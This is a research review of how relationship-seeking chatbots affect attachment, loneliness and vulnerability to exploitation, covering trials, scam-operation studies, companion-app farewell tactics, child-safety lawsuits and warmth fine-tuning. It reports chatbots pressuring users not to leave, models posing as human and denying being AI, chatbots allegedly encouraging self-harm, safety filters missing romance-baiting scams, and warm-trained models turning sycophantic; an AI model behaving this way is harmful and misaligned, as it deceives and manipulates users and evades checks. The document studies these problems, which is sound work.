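The dependency pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot than among those who had a relationship-avoiding one, or one more person for every 23. The difference was about 9 points, or one more person for every 11, between people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot and people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

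"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness were enough to earn the label. Nobody checked whether these people lost sleep, neglected their friends or tried to stop and couldn't. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

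### Moderate friendliness works best

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and desire for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. People found the most relationship-seeking version less likeable and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the unease people can feel at a robot that looks almost human.

To measure relationship-seeking in commercial chatbots, the researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 matched the Llama model steered at a strength of 0.28. If the trend had continued, typical models would have moved closer to the steering strength that produced the strongest attachment.

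That inference assumes that two models with the same score affect people the same way. A much more capable model might seem natural at a high level of friendliness that seemed forced in Llama, which would move the peak. The survey also doesn't cover 2026 models, whose developers may have changed their approach.

### Does the bond deepen?

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt less understood as the weeks passed. Ratings fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions of the model, and slightly faster with the more relationship-seeking ones. The researchers contrast this with human relationships, in which the early excitement also fades but mutual understanding usually grows.

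Other research has found the opposite. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a study in which users of AI companions reported deeper trust and more self-disclosure over time. Those users had chosen their companions and could have stopped using them if they felt misunderstood, whereas Kirk and colleagues assigned people a chatbot at random and paid them to come back.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is harder to dismiss, because it also reports a randomised trial, which followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Participants who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. Neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The participants discussed their own decisions in every session, whereas half of those in the British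 trial debated policy. The American trial also used GPT-4o, which may have been better at following what people told it. Whichever explanation is right, people don't inevitably feel less understood by a chatbot after talking to it for weeks.

People who already have an AI companion may also bring their feelings about it to a new one. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 companion users, then had 110 of them talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants saw it differently from their own companion at first, but their views of the two began to converge in the third week.

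This suggests that part of the bond comes from the user's expectations and habits, and that these can transfer to another chatbot within a few conversations. But all the participants already used AI companions, so the study can't show how quickly other people would form such a bond. People's ratings of any chatbot might also become less extreme as they get used to it, which could produce some of the convergence.

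### Feeling heard and feeling lonely

Chatbots can make lonely people feel better, at least for a while. In the experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2026), talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help. In a week-long study, the companion consistently reduced loneliness. The quality of the chatbot's conversation explained part of the benefit, but feeling heard mattered more. Sasin, a business school in Bangkok, reports in its summary of the research that the loneliest people benefited most but the relief was temporary.

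So responsiveness can be good for people in itself, and an isolated person who feels heard for ten minutes has gained something even if the feeling doesn't last. Kirk and colleagues also found that people's mood after a conversation was about 2.5 points better with a relationship-seeking chatbot than with a relationship-avoiding one, though this advantage shrank over the month.

Longer trials have found little lasting improvement. After four weeks, relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to anxiety, depression, loneliness, social connection or general wellbeing. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who talked to the chatbot only once, the political group had improved a little and the emotional group was no worse off. Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional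 conversations may have replaced something more useful rather than doing direct harm.

Human companionship may help more. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI friend and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot helped no more than the journal. This is compatible with the evidence of short-term relief, because a conversation can cheer someone up in the evening without making them less lonely by the end of term. A fellow student can also become a friend they see in person.

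### Heavy use and human company

A four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI found no significant effect of the chatbot's style or the type of conversation on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

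People who used the chatbot more had worse results on all four measures, whichever version they had. Those who trusted the chatbot and felt drawn to it were also more likely to become emotionally dependent. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use. The trial also couldn't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

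Averages may also hide a small group of people with serious problems. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations alongside the trial and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. A month-long trial with a cross-section of the public will include few such people.

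Longer studies have not clearly shown whether loneliness or heavy use comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Greater use of chatbots for company predicted greater loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt later.

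*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an AI companion service, and linked sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, about a year after the first. The researchers corrected for this dropout statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about the people who left.

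Taking the chatbot away gives better evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty services. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met more people in person. Among the 442 who answered a survey two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. As in the other trials, general wellbeing did not change.

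Most of these people had used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so a friendly manner probably isn't the main explanation. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A brusque chatbot that answered every practical question could have the same effect, so making chatbots less friendly might not prevent it.

A chatbot's agreement may also make human company seem worse by comparison. In the three-week trial of sycophantic AI, which kept tone constant, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The two groups did not differ in emotional wellbeing or in how much time they spent with other people.

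The researchers think satisfaction fell because participants compared the chatbot with the people in their lives. Participants felt 0.56 points less understood by the neutral chatbot than by those people, but only 0.13 points less understood by the sycophantic one. Friends who sometimes disagree can't easily compete with a chatbot that never does. The drop in satisfaction is small and the measure was exploratory, but it is still notable after only twelve conversations.

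### Would attached users do what a chatbot asked?

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a relationship-seeking manner increased attachment, disclosure and reliance, although mostly by only a few points. Fraudsters spend weeks trying to create the same three conditions. Someone who would miss a chatbot has a reason to keep talking to it, and someone who confides in it reveals fears and financial details that could make a false story convincing. A person who routinely follows its advice may also follow a harmful suggestion.

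People's comfort with sharing personal thoughts was high even without a relationship-seeking manner. Across all versions, it averaged 68 out of 100, well above the averages for the other signs of attachment. Making chatbots colder might therefore do little to stop people confiding in them. However, the question measured how comfortable people felt, not what they revealed, and telling a chatbot about a bad night's sleep is much less risky than sharing a bank balance.

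After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people were also about 5 points more inclined to think that AI really is conscious, but a single conversation had no such effect. People who think a chatbot can feel pain may find it harder to refuse its requests, though the researchers didn't report testing this.

Apart from a week-long fraud experiment, the trials of long conversations have mostly measured how people feel about a chatbot, rather than whether they yield to a harmful request. The trial of sycophantic AI comes fairly close to testing the latter. Its conversations were about unwise things someone was considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was also more self-centred than the other chatbots' advice. But a chatbot that supports what someone already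 wants to do is not asking them for anything, and agreeing to send it money would be a much larger step than following its advice.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of conversations that could show whether persuasion builds up over time. In it, 770 Italian adults talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation. Each person kept the same model and topic throughout. After every session, they rated how much their opinion had changed and how convinced they still were of their original arguments. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a relevant charity.

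The paper describes the data but doesn't report whether these answers changed from week to week. Even a clear trend would be weak evidence about rapport. The chatbots had instructions to point out fallacies in the user's opening arguments and never to let the user change the subject, which is unlikely to build rapport. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and those who stayed may have enjoyed arguing more than most people do.

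Every week, participants in Kirk and colleagues' study also discussed moral dilemmas with the chatbot, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The results, which the researchers planned to report separately, could show whether people donate more after discussing it with a chatbot they have grown attached to.

Donation results would need careful interpretation, because chatbots can raise money without getting to know anyone. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 did better than professional fundraisers by giving people information about what a donation would achieve. A study would therefore need to compare friendly and distant chatbots making the same appeal after the same number of weeks. An appeal for a real charity would still be a mild test, since most people have no reason to resist one, whereas a fraudster has to overcome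 a victim's reluctance to give up their savings.

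## Can trust built in conversation be used to exploit people?

No ethics board would approve an experiment in which a chatbot befriended volunteers and then took their savings. The evidence on exploitation therefore comes from people who worked for fraudsters, a week-long experiment that ended in a harmless request, studies of companion apps that try to stop users leaving, and lawsuits over children who used chatbots.

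### How fraudsters use language models

For their study of romance baiting, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. The insiders were 115 low-level workers and 30 people in more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

According to the insiders, workers first message large numbers of strangers. They ask about each person's job, family, daily routine and investing experience, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They spend weeks or months winning the trust of the rest, then hand each victim over to a senior colleague, who promotes a fake investment platform. The platform pays the victim small profits at first, and the victim then faces growing demands for money.

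In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% worked on finding targets and building trust. So most of the labour in this fraud is friendly conversation, which language models are good at. Because somebody else asks for the money, a model could do that labour without ever mentioning an investment. Training a model to refuse to promote fake investments would therefore do little to hinder the fraud.

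Chatbots can also collect the personal details that fraudsters use to choose their targets. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots built to collect such details could get users to disclose them.

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 people interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies to victims. A worker managing dozens of conversations could therefore seem attentive in all of them. But nobody described a model handling the whole trust-building stage alone. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model.

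OpenAI's reports on the accounts it has banned describe similar uses. *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) covers a group, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), criminals and other offenders mostly added AI to their existing routines rather than designing new ones around it.

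One Cambodian network ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. It used both an automated chatbot and workers who wrote messages with ChatGPT's help, a combination that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls unusual.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another network in more detail. Its members used dating profiles to build trust before proposing investments in cryptocurrency or gold, and some held long romantic conversations with their targets. Members also posed as police officers demanding fines and as gambling sites offering bonuses that were about to expire. Their messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of people and that some victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

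A company wrote these reports about the misuse of its own product, and they cover only the operations it caught. They are good evidence that fraudsters find models useful, but they can't show whether a model's responsiveness wins over people whom a worker using a phrasebook would have failed to persuade.

### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could build trust as well as a person could. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would get to know two people online over seven days, but one of the two was a language model. The volunteers texted each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and both partners followed a plan modelled on fraudsters' methods but without the romance. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

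Of the 32 people who began the study, 22 finished it. They trusted the model more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest in emotional trust and feelings of connection. They also rated the model as more reliable, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.076).

The model also persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners. In a group of 22, that is about ten people versus four.

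A difference of six people is weak evidence. Gressel and colleagues call it significant but give no p-value. The usual test would put it between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people installed both apps. It would fall below the conventional 0.05 threshold only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's. The apps also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app, which some participants may have had more use for.

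The result on trust is firmer because each participant rated both partners. But it comes from comparing one model with one group of people, who had six hours of training and texted as part of their university jobs. They may have found the work tedious, and Gressel and colleagues expect real fraudsters to do better.

Responsiveness could explain the model's success. One participant called it a very good listener and said it "made me feel heard and understood", which is close to the definition of perceived partner responsiveness. Participants also sent the model 70% to 80% of all their messages. However, the model may have succeeded because it had more to talk about, wrote more fluently or restarted lapsed conversations more quickly. To isolate responsiveness, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same model, one attentive and one merely polite, that both made the same request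 after a week.

Some participants in the experiment briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, in one case because the replies were so kind, but nearly all of them accepted an ordinary excuse and carried on. When the researchers later revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained clues that people could use once they had a reason to. Trust may have stopped them from looking earlier, or it may never have occurred to them that a stranger in a study might be a machine. The experiment had no group that got to know a less likeable model, so it is impossible to tell which.

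Asking the model directly would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as human, then asked each of them, 100 times in all, whether it was an AI. None disclosed that it was. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### What the safety filters missed

Developers often use a separate program to catch harmful messages from a chatbot. Gressel and colleagues tested three such filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, each covering a week of contact and trust-building. Three specialists in this fraud checked a sample for realism.

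The filters detected none of the fraud. They flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the conversations, but always for unrelated reasons. One filter classified an affectionate joke about somebody's awkwardness as harassment.

OpenAI's and Google's filters check mainly for abusive language, and they also missed all the invented tax scams, which relied on threats and urgency, so their failure here has little to do with friendliness. The failure of Meta's Llama Guard 3 is more informative, because it flagged 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of a set of online shopping scams. It could detect a fraudulent demand, but the romance-baiting conversations stopped before anyone made one. No filter that judges messages one by one could have done much better, since an honest friend might have written any of these messages.

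### When users say goodbye

A company can also exploit its users' trust, and unlike a fraudster, it can do so legally and at scale. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they make more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user tries to leave.

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot, as they would to a person. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among the longest ones. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave and gives the app a last chance to reply.

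To see how apps use that chance, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, the companion answered 37% of the goodbyes with emotional pressure to stay, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon, pleading loneliness or hinting at something interesting still to come. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which aims to improve wellbeing, never did this.

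Flourish's record shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay, but it doesn't establish that the other companies planned to apply that pressure. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters picked at random, and users create many of the characters on such apps. A possessive reply may come from the way someone wrote a jealous boyfriend character, or from lovers' quarrels in the fiction used to train the model. The company still profits from the extra time users spend chatting, so it has little reason to look for the cause.

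De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults to find out whether these replies work. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended in one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. These were the averages:

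| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Likelihood of quitting the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
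| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times as much engagement, a figure that best matches the number of messages. The time spent rose about sixfold but amounted to less than a minute and a half.

People who received the hint of one more thing to say stayed out of curiosity, and those who received the other replies often wrote back in anger. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. Participants reported these feelings after the conversation ended, so the evidence for them is less direct than the evidence that the replies kept people engaged.

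The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, even to a chatbot that had pretended to grab their arm, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening. People apparently bring the manners of human conversation to a chatbot, which makes it awkward to leave while it is still talking.

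The hint of one more thing to say kept people longest, yet it was the reply least likely to make them want to quit the app. They recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but didn't seem to mind much. Customers may therefore leave a clingy chatbot but keep using one that teases them, so market pressure may not remove manipulative design. However, users might tire of the same trick if they met it every night.

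### Does a longer conversation make the trick work better?

If rapport helped these replies work, they should work better on people who have had more time to develop it. In another experiment, 1,160 people talked to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The chatbot then gave either a neutral reply or the hint that had worked best before.

The hint worked again, and it was equally effective after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. People who had talked for 15 minutes stayed no longer than those who had talked for 5. The hint raised curiosity from 50 to 68 on a 100-point scale after the short conversation and from 52 to 68 after the long one, while enjoyment barely changed.

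This is good evidence that the curiosity hook works on near-strangers, but a poor test of whether rapport makes people easier to exploit. Ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot may not produce much rapport, and the researchers didn't measure whether it had. They also tested only the curiosity hook, and anyone might feel curious about an unfinished sentence. A chatbot's message that it needs the user appeals to their relationship, so its effect could depend much more on how much rapport has developed. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen appeals to guilt.

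The researchers also told participants their time was up and asked them to choose a farewell from a list, so the participants hadn't decided to leave on their own. Someone who needs to go to bed may resist a hook that works on someone with nothing else to do.

Rapport could also help an app indirectly by leading to more goodbyes, and so more chances to use the trick, even if each attempt is no more effective. People said goodbye more often in longer conversations, and Kirk and colleagues' participants did so more often after a month than after a single chat.

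### Children and companion chatbots

Researchers can't run experiments like these on whether a chatbot will draw a child into a sexual relationship or away from their family. Most of what the public knows comes from lawsuits, in which one side chooses the examples, and from company documents those lawsuits have made public.

The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother sued in 2024. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), she claimed that the chatbots fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with a child and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, so no court decided whether the claim was true.

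That month, Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the product encourages suicide, isolation and psychological manipulation and exposes minors to sexual conversations. It argues that the company's imitation of friendship exploits children's difficulty in telling real friends from artificial ones. It also cites chatbots that call themselves therapists or doctors.

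Kentucky released its examples in October, when it refiled the complaint without redactions. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports that one chatbot allegedly insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended starvation. Another allegedly encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. The state says at least some of the users were children, but it is unclear how these conversations came about. Character.AI has said it prioritises users' safety.

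Not all of these examples involve a chatbot that charms its victims. A chatbot that calls someone ugly has failed to build rapport, and the insult could hurt a child who had never used it before. Encouraging a person who is already considering self-harm is closer to sycophancy, because the chatbot goes along with what the user seems to want. The simulated therapy chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval did much the same. Only the claims about isolation and a romantic bond resemble grooming, in which trust comes before harm, although no adult abuser was directing the chatbot in the cases described.

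Several other states have investigated Character.AI and, according to the Illinois statement, identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law. That claim is stronger than one family's lawsuit because investigators can demand documents, but it isn't a finding that the company broke the law.

Character.AI has not admitted the allegations, but in November 2025 it stopped offering open-ended chats to people who gave their age as under 18. Kentucky says a child can still get in by entering a false date of birth.

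The company's bankruptcy in October 2026 exposed another way to profit from trust. Its records include private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, which a buyer might want. Users who confided in a character had presumably never thought about who might own the conversation later. *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* (Bell, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the chats on offer included explicit conversations with children. In early December, the company announced a winning bidder and said that it would not transfer under-18s' accounts or data.

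Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal Meta documents that New Mexico filed in its lawsuit against the company. According to these documents, Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed explicit conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. An employee's message about what Zuckerberg wanted is better evidence than a lawyer's summary, but it is still second-hand.

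In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were mistaken and removed them. Senator Edward Markey cited the report in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, which urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots. The rulebook doesn't show how many children had such conversations or what effect the conversations had.

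New Mexico won its case against Meta. The New Mexico Department of Justice puts the total judgment at $942 million, on claims of unfair practices and public nuisance. Those claims were mostly about social media, such as recommendation systems that allegedly steered children towards harmful material. But PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the judge's August order also restricted Meta's AI chatbots. The restrictions apply only in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal.

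IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that an order of this kind can address only harms that are already happening or highly probable. So the judge presumably thought that the chatbots posed at least a probable risk to children, which is a weaker conclusion than finding that they had groomed or isolated anyone.

None of this evidence shows how often companion chatbots harm children. The lawsuits involve the worst cases, and some teenagers may turn to a chatbot because they are already unhappy. Companies still don't need a controlled trial to decide that their chatbots shouldn't flirt with 13-year-olds.

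### When exploitation depends on rapport

The Cambodian network that posed as both lovers and police officers is a useful comparison because it used friendship on some people and fear on others. A fake fine can frighten a stranger into paying within a day, whereas courtship costs weeks of wages. Fraudsters still pay those wages, and they drop targets with whom they can't establish an emotional connection, so they evidently think rapport is worth the expense.

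Scammers can probably take more money from people whose trust they have first gained in conversation. Gressel and colleagues report that victims of romance baiting frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Few people would send that much to a stranger, even after receiving a frightening letter. Fake profits and real withdrawals also persuade victims, but they might never have opened the investment platform if someone they considered a friend hadn't recommended it.

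However, people who are still replying when the request comes, after weeks of conversation, may have been unusually trusting from the start, because sceptics stop replying or the fraudsters drop them. Interviews can't separate this existing trust from any that the conversation creates. The difference affects how better models would help fraudsters. If the conversations mainly find trusting people, a model will help by searching through more people at lower cost. If the conversations make people trusting, a more responsive model could also win over some who would have refused a human fraudster.

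Of the tricks companion apps use, the curiosity hook clearly works without rapport, but a plea not to leave is harder to judge. In the experiment, the plea kept people for only 42 seconds on average and annoyed many of them, but they had met the chatbot just 15 minutes earlier. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study felt sadder about ending their conversations after a month than at the start. The same plea might hold them for much longer, but nobody has yet published a test of it on people who are attached to a chatbot.

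Whether a chatbot needs a child's trust to harm them depends on the harm. A sexual message can harm a child who neither likes nor trusts the chatbot, and a developer can forbid such messages without making the chatbot less friendly. But a chatbot can hardly isolate a child from friends unless the child prefers its company. A developer who wants to prevent isolation therefore can't rely on screening individual messages and may have to limit how close the relationship becomes.

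Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study were nearly as comfortable confiding in the distant chatbots as in the friendly ones. A company could therefore probably collect plenty of valuable secrets to sell, even with a chatbot that builds very little rapport.

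## Can a model be trained to be warm without becoming sycophantic?

Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that users can accept an honest answer from a warm chatbot. Building a chatbot that is both warm and honest may be harder, because training a model to sound kinder may also change what it tells people.

Developers can make a model warmer by fine-tuning it on friendly replies. If those replies differ from ordinary ones only in tone, the model should give the same answers in a kinder way. Two research teams published tests of this in 2026. Both found that the retrained models often did worse than before, but the teams disagree about whether warmth was the cause.

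### Five warmer models

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the results: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) and GPT-4o.

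The researchers measured warmth by estimating how much more likely a reply was to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". By this measure, warmth rose sharply over two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after the second pass. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

The models then answered questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the topic. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart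 attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might reply that coughing can "sometimes provide relief".

The *Nature* abstract reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points. The larger figures presumably come from the worst-affected models and from questions in which the user also expressed feelings or false beliefs. When the user mentioned being sad, the gap in errors between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no reliable difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

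To test for sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues added a wrong answer to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. In the same analysis, the gap was 6.8 points when the user included neither. So most of the warm models' extra errors did not depend on the user suggesting a wrong answer. The models had become less accurate in general and also somewhat more sycophantic.

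A sample answer in the 2025 preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that the warm Mistral model used phrases of agreement out of habit. A user asked it who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The model apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user they were "absolutely right" and named John Swinney. There had been no mix-up, and the user had made no claim. The right answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney replaced.

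The training material may have encouraged this. The rewriting instructions told GPT-4o to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, to reassure the user and to validate their feelings. This affects more than tone, because it is awkward to contradict someone in a reply that begins by validating them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link between warmth and agreement may have started earlier, with human writing in which kindness and honesty conflict, or with preference training in which raters rewarded kindness over accuracy.

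After warmth training, the models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused openly harmful requests about as often, though this doesn't show how they would respond to a more skilful attacker. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

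Fine-tuning itself can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. GPT-4o produced these by removing the friendliness from the warm versions. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They were consistently lower than the warm models', and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

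### Is the training data to blame?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) offers distribution shift as another explanation. Training a model on one kind of text can make it worse at tasks that need another. The shared ChatGPT conversations ramble over many turns, whereas most of the tests consist of a single factual question. Training on such conversations might worsen test results whatever their tone.

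To check, they assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and made three versions. The first kept the original replies, and the second made every reply warm. The third matched the tone to the situation: direct for facts, maths and code, firm when a user was mistaken, professional for medical, legal and other risky subjects, and warm for personal troubles. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3) on each version.

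Training on the original replies was enough to lower the DeepSeek model's scores from 82% to 55% in maths and from 49% to 35% in trivia. Training on warm replies lowered them less, to 59% in maths and 44% in trivia.

The team then built a smaller set of 4,803 examples from training material for the kinds of task in the tests. GPT-4o wrote the replies, either all warm or with the tone matched to the task. These are the main results for Llama:

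| Test (higher is better) | Before training | Chats, original tone | Chats, all warm | Chats, matched tone | Tasks, all warm | Tasks, matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 39% | 25% | 41% | 30% | 38% | 41% |
| Avoiding misconceptions | 74% | 65% | 65% | 68% | 74% | 71% |
| Trivia | 66% | 64% | 60% | 59% | 66% | 67% |
| Medical knowledge | 59% | 57% | 56% | 61% | 59% | 55% |
| Honesty under pressure | 50% | 34% | 42% | 70% | 27% | 42% |
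| Resisting sycophancy | 3.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 | 3.36 | 3.61 | 3.57 |

The honesty test pressures a model to assert something false, for instance by requesting an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax. The model fails if its response contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally. The sycophancy test describes a user with an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the model to choose an answer. The score is the share of questions on which the model's choice differs from the user's. GPT-4o rated the empathy of replies to counselling questions.

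On most tests, training on relevant tasks did much less damage than training on general chats, even when every reply was warm. This supports Shi and colleagues' view that the choice of training material matters a lot.

Matching the tone to the task also improved resistance to sycophancy in all three models, from 3.7% to 9.6% for Llama, from 6.4% to 7.9% for Qwen3 and from 4.3% to 5.6% for DeepSeek. These are small gains from a very low base, since even the best version of Llama sided with the user on more than 90% of questions. Training DeepSeek to be uniformly warm produced the same gain. But matching the tone lowered Llama's success rate in writing code from 43% to 32%.

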